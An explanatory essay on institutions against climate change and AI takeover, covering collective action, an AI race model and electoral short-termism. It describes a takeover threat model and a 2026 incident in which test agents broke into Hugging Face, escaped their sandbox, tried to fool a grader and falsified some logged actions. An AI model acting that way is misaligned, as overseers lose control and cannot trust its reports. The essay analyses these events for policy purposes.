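# Institutional reform for long-run existential threats: climate change and AI takeover

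## What the two threats are and what institutions do

Climate change is the long-term warming of the planet caused by burning coal, oil and gas, clearing forests and other activities that release greenhouse gases. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain decisive power that humans can no longer take back. Scientists already measure warming every year, whereas no takeover has happened and researchers disagree about whether one could. Both dangers arise from activities that firms and states find profitable, and no single firm or state can remove either danger by stopping those activities on its own.

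Much of the debate is therefore about institutions. An institution is a lasting set of rules, together with the bodies that apply them, that shapes what people, firms or states do. The 2015 Paris Agreement, for example, obliges states to submit climate pledges and meet every year. But the latest meeting, in November 2026, ended without an overall agreement, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026).

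### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) takes to include a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The paper sets the lower limit at roughly a tenth of the world's population but applies it loosely. One of its examples is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, or at most about one person in eighteen. Whether humanity could recover is a clearer test, because people who survive a catastrophe with their freedom intact can still change the rules that failed to protect them.

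Two concepts from economics explain why such risks build up. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. For example, the owner of a coal plant sells the electricity, while farmers on another continent bear part of the damage from the plant's carbon dioxide. A public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it, such as the eradication of smallpox.

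In a collective action problem, each party does better by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Suppose that each of ten countries can spend $5 billion on an emissions cut worth $1 billion to each of the ten. A country that cuts alone loses $4 billion. If all ten cut, each comes out $5 billion ahead, but a country that holds back while the other nine cut comes out $9 billion ahead. Each country does better by holding back whatever the others do, because its own cut costs it $5 billion and brings it only $1 billion in benefits.

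### Where climate change stands

The lower of the Paris Agreement's two temperature limits is 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level, and the world has already warmed by about 1.4 °C. In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) said exceeding the limit was "unavoidable" and likely to happen within a few years, according to Scientific American's *U.N. admits exceeding the 1.5-degree-Celsius global warming target is ‘unavoidable’*. Health Policy Watch reported that the one pathway that would have kept the world within its remaining carbon budget required carbon dioxide emissions to fall steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031.

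UNEP followed in October with its annual comparison of the emissions cuts countries have pledged and the cuts needed. The figures below come from the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Even on the best pathway UNEP assessed, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century and then has roughly an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. To follow that pathway, countries would have to cut emissions to 18% below 2025 levels by 2030 and 45% below by 2035. Their current pledges, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 5 to 8% by 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035. Under current policies, warming would reach about 2.8 °C by 2100 and continue afterwards.

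Warming on that scale is clearly a global catastrophic risk, but researchers disagree about whether it is also an existential one. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord considered whether warming could cause an existential catastrophe directly, for example by leaving no region habitable, and judged this very unlikely. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues objected that researchers had paid too little attention to warming above 3 °C, and that the danger lies largely in indirect effects: failed harvests, conflict between states, and societies too weakened to recover from the next shock.

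Much of this disagreement is about how to classify deaths. If a drought helps to start a war and the war turns nuclear, one analyst will count the deaths under nuclear weapons and another under climate change. The choice still matters in practice, because someone who fears mainly the indirect effects has reason to spend on food reserves and on keeping peace between states as well as on cutting emissions.

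### How a takeover would come about

The usual argument does not require a machine that is conscious or hates people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace several routes to disaster, and for the one in which AI systems act on their own they draw on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In outline it goes like this:

1. Companies build systems that can plan and carry out long sequences of actions, because such systems are useful.
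2. Training gives some of these systems objectives that differ from what the developers intended. A developer can reward only what it can measure, and a system may learn to produce the measurement without the result.
3. For a great many objectives, it helps to have more resources, to keep running and to face fewer restrictions. A system that plans well may therefore pursue these things as means, even though nobody made them its goal.
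4. Businesses and governments connect the systems to computer networks, money and important decisions.
5. The systems' abilities outgrow people's capacity to watch and stop them, and attempts to correct them fail.
6. The loss of control becomes permanent.

AI takeover could also happen slowly, without a revolt. Organisations would hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each for a sensible reason, until people had no realistic way of taking the decisions back. Humans could in principle remain alive and even prosperous afterwards.

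There are doubts about nearly every step. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the danger seriously, stress that step 3 does not imply that every capable system must seek power, and that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole chain. Extinction needs further explanation, because people live all over the world in very different conditions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that capability is not the same as power. Firms and public bodies adopt new technology slowly and decide how much authority to give it, so they have many chances to keep control. The reply is that competition can push them to hand over authority faster than is prudent. The main disagreement is then about step 4, which concerns how organisations behave as much as it concerns machines.

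### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well they could exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps, and gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to reach one another and the internet.

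OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the incident, two from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on a message board that no human had authorised. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and looked for ways to fool the program that graded them. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grading worked, whereas Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the grader did not contain the check that the agents were trying to get round.

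This is good evidence for parts of steps 2, 3 and 5. The agents pursued a score rather than the task, and they collected passwords and access to get it. In some of their reasoning, they wrote that Hugging Face was outside the assignment. Oversight was also slow. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. One OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn of its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

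The incident is not evidence of an attempted takeover. The agents were trying to get a test result, they got in each other's way, and OpenAI could stop the runs and lock away the model chiefly responsible once it understood what was happening. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". We also can't infer from the incident how often such behaviour would occur under full safeguards. The investigators had six days on site and looked mostly at a single week. Based on the investigation, one of them, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and added a forecast that it "might be the last one we get".

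### Putting numbers on the risks

Ord's estimates are the most often quoted. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the hundred years from 2020 at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and about 1 in 10 from AI whose aims conflict with ours. He presented these figures as his own judgement, accurate to within a factor of about three.

Newer estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among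 AI specialists and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records on other questions.

Carlsmith's calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes it easy to see where such gaps come from. He split the argument into six claims about the period to 2070, gave each a probability on condition that the earlier ones hold, and multiplied:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

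The two values of 0.40 are for the claims that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and that failures grow until humanity as a whole loses power. Raising both values to 0.80 makes the overall estimate about 20%, while lowering both to 0.10 makes it 0.3%. Carlsmith later revised his own estimate to more than 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from how many houses have burned in the past, but there is no record of past civilisations that built advanced AI, and so no base rate. Ord's figure for climate has the same weakness, although physics makes the warming itself far more predictable than the behaviour of future AI. The ratio between Ord's two figures is therefore too unreliable to justify a government spending a hundred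 times as much on AI as on climate. But the lack of a base rate does not justify treating the risk as zero, and governments protect against many things whose odds they cannot state.

### How the threats differ

For the design of institutions the features in the table matter more than the probabilities.

| | Climate change | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Nearly 200 states and billions of emitters | A small number of companies at the frontier, mostly in the US and China |
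| Speed | Decades | Unknown; possibly days once a failure starts |
| Measurability | Tonnes of gas and degrees of warming | No agreed scale for dangerous capability or for control |
| Reversibility | Partial and expensive | None after the event; shutdown may be possible before it |
| Who gains from the activity | Fuel producers and everyone who uses cheap energy | Developers, investors, users and states that seek an advantage |
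| Does partial failure give time to learn? | Yes, though damage accumulates meanwhile | Perhaps, if people notice the failure and can contain it |

Several of these entries need qualifying. The G20 countries account for three quarters of greenhouse gas emissions (Daily Sabah, *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*), so a fairly small group of governments could make most of the necessary cuts. The number of companies developing advanced AI is also small, but it may not stay that way. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. A licensing scheme designed for a handful of companies would then have to cover far more.

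The two threats develop at very different speeds. UNEP estimates that five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level add about 0.1 °C to peak warming. The agents at OpenAI went from the first message on the main message board to running code on another company's servers in about three days. A body that meets once a year can follow the climate problem, even if it acts too late. For AI, somebody must have the authority to intervene within hours, under rules that lawmakers wrote beforehand.

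Pricing a harm requires measuring it. A government can tax carbon dioxide by the tonne because a tonne from one chimney does the same damage as a tonne from another. Sienicki and Sienicki express the AI problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between the capabilities of AI systems at a given time and society's capacity to control them, but they concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure. Without a unit to tax, regulators have to rely on tests, inspections and proxies such as compute, the processing power used to train and run models.

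Climate change may be only partly reversible. Bringing warming back to 1.5 °C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, roughly eight years of global emissions, and UNEP doubts that this is possible at such a scale. Even if temperatures fell, lost ice sheets and coral reefs might not recover. Still, each tonne of emissions avoided helps, however late the decision. Once an AI takeover is complete, late action would bring no such partial benefit, which is a reason for safeguards that apply before a company trains or releases a system.

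The gains from fossil fuels and AI are distributed differently, which affects the politics. Cheap fossil energy benefits nearly every voter, so a carbon price has opponents everywhere. The profits of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) go to fewer people. Developers would lose control along with everyone else in a takeover, which ought to make them careful, but competition between them can outweigh that incentive.

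People can learn from a partial failure only if they can tell what went wrong. Decades of climate measurements have left little doubt about what is going wrong, though governments still responded too slowly. With AI, the record may be unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified some of their logged actions. The changes were small and meant to deceive an automated grader rather than people, but falsified logs are still a problem for an investigator who depends on them.

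### What an institution can do

Institutions can do six jobs against threats like these, and most real ones combine several.

- **Inform.** A public body gathers facts that no single party would collect or publish, as UNEP does when it adds up national pledges.
- **Price.** A tax or a permit makes the person who causes an externality pay for it. A carbon tax is the standard case.
- **Represent.** An office speaks for people who have no vote, above all those not yet born. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016.
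- **Forbid.** A law or treaty rules an activity out. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.
- **Commit.** A rule makes it costly for a later government or firm to break an earlier promise. The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires ministers to set legal limits on emissions years ahead.
- **Verify.** Inspectors check that a party does what it promised, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it accounts for a state's nuclear material. The outside investigators at OpenAI did a little of this work for AI, but they came by agreement with the company, and the company could strike non-public information from their report.

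## Why individual and voluntary action falls short

Suppose that a contribution to a public good costs the giver 100 and produces benefits worth 300, shared equally among a million people. The giver gets back 0.0003, a net loss of 99.9997. If all million people contribute, each receives 300, a net gain of 200. Each person still has a reason to keep the money, even if everyone in the group understands this.

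The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why members of large groups have less reason to contribute to a public good. If a $100 contribution produces $300 in benefits shared equally among n people, the contributor gets back $300/n. The contributor therefore profits in a group of two, breaks even in a group of three and loses money in any larger group. Olson concluded that large groups rarely provide public goods unless somebody compels members to pay, as a tax office does, or offers contributors a private reward, such as the insurance that some trade unions gave their members. Small groups are more likely to provide them, especially if one member gains enough to pay for everything alone.

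Groups do sometimes solve the problem without a tax office. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared long-lived schemes for sharing pastures, forests and irrigation water with schemes that had collapsed, and published the results in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the common pasture as he could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. The schemes that lasted generally had these features:

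- clear limits on who may use the resource, and rules that suit local conditions
- a say for the users in changing the rules
- monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that lets the users organise themselves
- in large schemes, smaller units that run their own affairs within the whole.

Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for these conditions. But Ostrom's groups had between 50 and 15,000 members, most of whom depended heavily on the resource, and members could monitor one another, for example by counting a neighbour's cows. Billions of emitters are in a very different position, though a handful of AI companies might not be.

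### Does one person's pollution matter?

Olson's calculation counts only what the giver gets back. Many people also care about what their actions do to others, and philosophers disagree about whether this gives them a reason to emit less.

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines taking a fuel-hungry car for a Sunday drive, just for fun. Climate change will happen with or without the drive, and nobody can point to a flood or drought that the driver would have prevented by staying at home. Sinnott-Armstrong tests a long list of moral principles and finds none that clearly forbids the drive. He does accept a duty to get governments to act.

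Shelly Kagan replied to the argument that one person's choices make no difference in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), using the example of a butcher who orders 25 more chickens after every 25th sale. Only one purchase in 25 triggers an order, but that order is for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is 1/25 × 25, or one more chicken ordered. If climate damage also comes in steps, a driver who doesn't know where the next step lies should multiply the chance of reaching it by the harm it would do. The result is the average harm per unit of emissions. John Broome took a similar view in *Climate Matters* (2012), estimating very roughly that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country destroy more than six months of healthy human life in total.

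We can do the calculation for the Sunday drive. Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. A 100 km drive in a large car emits about 25 kg, or 0.025 tonnes:

0.025 ÷ 4,434 ≈ 0.0000056, or about one death per 177,000 drives

Bressler's figure is only a rough guide, because it is based on more warming than current policies imply and the low end of his range is below zero.

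Critics such as Julia Nefsky and Mark Budolfson doubt that the expected effect of one person's action always equals the average effect. If a shop throws away unsold meat every week, for example, one fewer purchase will almost certainly not change its orders. This is a good objection in the case of meat, but it is weaker for carbon dioxide because warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, with no buffer like the shop's unsold stock to absorb an extra tonne. Kagan and Broome therefore have the stronger argument on whether individual emissions matter at all.

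Individuals' willingness to act may not be enough to solve the problem. Suppose that everyone emits the same amount and that one person in ten voluntarily cuts their emissions by a fifth. Total emissions fall by 2%. UNEP's best pathway requires a cut of 18% by 2030, for which nine people in ten would have to volunteer. Even if everyone did, emissions would fall by only 20%, less than half the 45% cut required by 2035. Volunteers in rich households would make larger cuts, because they emit more. But when volunteers buy less fuel, its price falls slightly, and other people burn some of the fuel the volunteers saved.

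### How far changed habits can go

The lockdowns of 2020 give some idea of how much a sudden change in daily life can cut emissions. Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues combined records of restrictions in 69 countries, which produce 97% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, with data on activity in six sectors. In early April 2020, daily emissions were about 17% below the 2019 average, with a range of 11 to 25%. Nearly half of the fall came from surface transport. Over the whole year, emissions fell by only about 5%, and in 2021 they rose again by most of that amount. On UNEP's best pathway, emissions would have to fall by nearly 8% every year between 2030 and 2035, with each cut adding to the previous ones.

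The COVID-19 lockdowns were compulsory, and few people would give up as much voluntarily. Power stations and steelworks also kept running on the same fuels. But the lockdowns provide little evidence about changes that take longer, such as replacing a boiler or eating less beef.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave a much higher figure in 2022. It estimated that demand-side changes could cut emissions from buildings, land transport and food by 40 to 70% by 2050, compared with what would otherwise happen. However, this includes new infrastructure and technology as well as new habits, and some habits, such as commuting by train, depend on infrastructure being built first. The IPCC estimated that social and behavioural change could rapidly cut emissions by at least 5%, but even that assumed policy support.

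Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, behavioural scientists who had themselves worked on changing individual behaviour, argued in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022) that their field had focused too much on individuals and too little on the rules and prices around them. They based this partly on the small effects of interventions aimed at individuals. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos examined 126 trials by two American nudge units, which try to steer people's choices without forbidding anything or changing prices. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the unit wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials in academic journals. Chater and Loewenstein also make a political argument, pointing out that the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal "carbon footprint", which draws attention to customers and away from producers.

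David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein tested the political claim in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). They asked some participants whether they would introduce a carbon tax, and gave others the additional option of a nudge that would provide households with renewable electricity unless they opted out. Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, offering the nudge reduced support for the tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the cost of the tax.

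These experiments recorded stated choices between policies on a page, so they don't show that real nudges have kept any country from having a carbon tax. Related studies also disagree. Seth Werfel found that people in Japan who had just ticked off their own energy-saving actions were less willing to support a higher carbon tax, whereas Gregg Sparkman and colleagues reported in 2021 that thinking about personal behaviour rarely weakens support for climate policy and can strengthen it. The evidence suggests that campaigns for individual action do little political harm if they don't exaggerate what it can achieve.

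### A model of the AI race

Few companies build frontier AI, and their leaders know one another, but the companies still face a version of Olson's problem. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that a company that slows down or pays for emergency capacity bears the full cost while everybody shares the benefit, so companies do too little of both.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the competition to build AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That team's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

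A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has now added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops trimming when the gain equals the loss:

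se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

At this point no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. The paper derives similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, so that differences in capability can outweigh even a complete lack of precautions, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
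|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous, except at higher values of μ when teams know only their own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

More surprisingly, information about capabilities can increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a smaller lead means less safety. This doesn't count against inspecting companies' precautions, because the dangerous information in the model concerns capability and the teams have no way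 to make binding promises about safety.

The model leaves out regulators, public opinion and any chance to learn from a small accident, so its percentages are not forecasts. But it shows that a race can be dangerous even when every team wants to avoid disaster and calculates correctly.

Uncertainty about where the danger starts makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which a group must contribute enough to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players didn't know where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. AI developers face the same uncertainty, because nobody knows at what level of capability human control would fail.

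### What AI workers and companies did in 2026

An employee who thinks the AI race is reckless can resign, but a resignation by itself does not change the race, and the replacement may be less worried. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led OpenAI's Safety Systems team, resigned and then said that the company had kept training and deploying the dangerous models it warned about. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or withholds models when it needs to slow down. Infobae counted at least 14 senior departures from the company during 2026.

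Employees have also tried to act together. On 28 July, staff of several rival companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had 1,224 signatures. It says that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not ask anyone to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), a policy expert who had talked to many signatories said they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one.

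The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this restraint the letter's main strength, because it allowed people who disagree about the size of the danger to sign. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the wording plays down the chance that AI destroys civilisation. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes both views and a rough count of the signatories, who made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These small minorities included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Signing hardly meant opposing management, since both companies endorsed the letter and OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

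According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. This may be too pessimistic, because a takeover would hurt the developers too. A company might therefore prefer a joint slowdown even to a race it expected to win. In that case, reliable verification that its rivals were slowing down might be enough for it to do the same. If it would rather race while the others hold back, verification would need to be backed by penalties.

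Companies did pause on their own in 2026. OpenAI paused frontier training during the summer after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During it, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences and repaired the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review, and said in October that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

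Anthropic announced in November that it would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, while smaller research runs continued. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or could check the new one, and that the company had released new models three weeks earlier.

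Voluntary pauses are possible despite competition, but they may not last long enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

Anthropic made a more demanding promise and later weakened it. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the unconditional pledge. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition closely resembles the leader's rule in the race model, s = Δ/e. The change can be defended on the grounds that the world may be no safer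 if a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it. But a pledge with this condition gives the least protection when the race is closest.

The companies are few enough, at least for now, to govern themselves as Ostrom's villagers did, but they have no monitors with access to every company and no agreed penalties. Competition law may also prevent them from making an agreement at all, as one OpenAI signatory of the letter warned. The September accord at the White House is voluntary, and Amodei concluded in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Lawmakers have also looked to the companies, and in September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on them to coordinate a slower pace among themselves, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

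### Individual acts that change institutions

The case against individual action applies mainly to acts meant to substitute for institutions. Individuals can have much larger effects by changing institutions, since laws and treaties also begin with people who vote, organise or speak out.

Voting is the simplest example. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that a single vote had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. Suppose such an election settles whether a country of 300 million people adopts a law that makes everyone contribute to a public good and leaves each person 200 better off. The total gain is 60 billion, so a vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of securing it is worth 1,000. By comparison, the contribution at the start of this section cost 100 and produced only 300. The voter's own expected gain is close to zero, so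 the argument works only for people who care about others. Real elections also rarely settle whether one particular law passes.

Professional norms can also become rules. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to draft safety rules. A year later the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. This is an encouraging precedent for AI, but not a close one, because the field was small and had little commercial money at stake.

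Whistleblowers supply facts that regulators and voters would otherwise lack, but they need legal protection. In a 2024 open letter reported by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of AI companies complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns in public. Employees of rival companies can also use open letters to share their views with each other. Staff at Google and OpenAI wrote one about military AI because, they said, the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

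One resignation in 2026 may have had a wider effect. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 9 September with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important staff still at the company endorsed his view. Public attention to the risk surged, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Three days later, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The timing suggests that the resignation played a part, but the employees' letter and the Hugging Face incident had already made such a move more likely, and Amodei gave the speed of recent progress as one of his reasons.

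Google's record shows how easily a company can reverse such gains. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. In 2025 it dropped the promise. When it negotiated a new Pentagon deal in 2026, the safety researcher Alex Turner rallied more than 250 colleagues behind a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Google signed a deal that, in Turner's view, set no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and he resigned.

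## Why elected governments put off prevention

From 1985 to 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on natural disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, according to *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). The study estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. If that is even roughly right, the government spent too little on preparedness under four presidents from both parties.

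Short-termism means giving later effects less weight than the decision-maker's own stated aims or evidence justify. A government is short-termist if it postpones a dam because the flood will probably come after the next election, but not if it postpones the dam because it has a better use for the money.

### Three kinds of cause

John and MacAskill's *Longtermist Institutional Reform* sorts the causes of delay into three kinds. Governments may not know enough about the future, may not care enough about it, or may work under rules that reward them for ignoring it. This classification comes from the philosophers Simon Caney, Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries.

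Uncertainty about the future does harm partly because people know the recent past much better, and repeating what worked last time takes less effort than making a forecast. John and MacAskill suggest that some officials may have assumed COVID-19 would behave like the earlier coronaviruses SARS and MERS, instead of working from the new virus's own rate of spread and death rate. SARS had infected only about 8,000 people worldwide before it was contained. It is reasonable to give an uncertain benefit less weight than a certain one, but governments can often reduce the uncertainty by funding research.

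Lack of motive includes impatience, which an official discount rate can build into the accounts, and the natural preference for family, friends and fellow citizens over people not yet born. It also includes procrastination. Suppose a levee costs $100 million and each year without it adds $10 million in expected flood damage. A minister who gives costs beyond the current year only 80% of their full weight compares $100 million for building now with 0.8 × $110 million, or $88 million, for building next year. Waiting looks cheaper, so the minister waits, then does the same sum a year later and waits again. After ten years the delay has added as much in expected damage as the levee costs, although the minister never decided against building it.

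Elections are the most widely discussed institutional cause of delay. Politicians want benefits that voters can see before the next election and costs that arrive after it. If a levee takes six years to build and a term lasts four, the minister who raises taxes to fund it takes the blame, and a successor may be in office when it is finished.

Short budget windows also discourage prevention, because official estimates of a law's cost usually stop after a few years or a decade. In 2006 the US Congress let high earners move retirement savings into accounts where they pay tax on the transfer instead of on withdrawal. The official estimate showed about $6.4 billion in extra revenue over ten years, but much of the tax lost on withdrawals would fall after the tenth year. Conversely, a flood programme that costs $10 billion in its first decade and saves $30 billion over the next two would appear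 in a ten-year estimate as a $10 billion loss.

All of these mechanisms are plausible, but it is hard to say how much each one matters. In its *Longtermist institutional reform report*, a guide for donors, Founders Pledge says it is uncertain about this and about how much policy would change if reformers removed the mechanisms.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra tested the electoral explanation with data on federal disaster spending, storm and flood damage, and the presidential vote in about 3,100 US counties. They covered the five elections from 1988 to 2004 and counted spending in the three years before each. They removed national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods does not distort the result.

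An increase in disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county raised the vote there for the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Spending on preparedness produced no detectable gain in votes.

The $15 figure comes from a separate calculation. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million, and damage in the following cycle was 0.105% lower. With average damage of $47 billion per cycle, that gives:

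0.00105 × $47.0 billion ≈ $49.4 million

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 saved per dollar in one cycle

Healy and Malhotra then added the savings in later cycles, reducing them by 4% a year for interest and 6% a year for wear, and got a total of about $15. The standard error of the 0.105% figure alone implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over projects that governments chose to fund, and the next project would probably save less. But even savings of $3 would justify more spending.

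Voters may have rewarded relief spending but not preparedness spending because of who received the money. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, not relief that went to local governments for work such as clearing debris. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so whether voters would reward such payments can't be determined from the data. Forgetfulness does not seem to explain the difference, since spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years.

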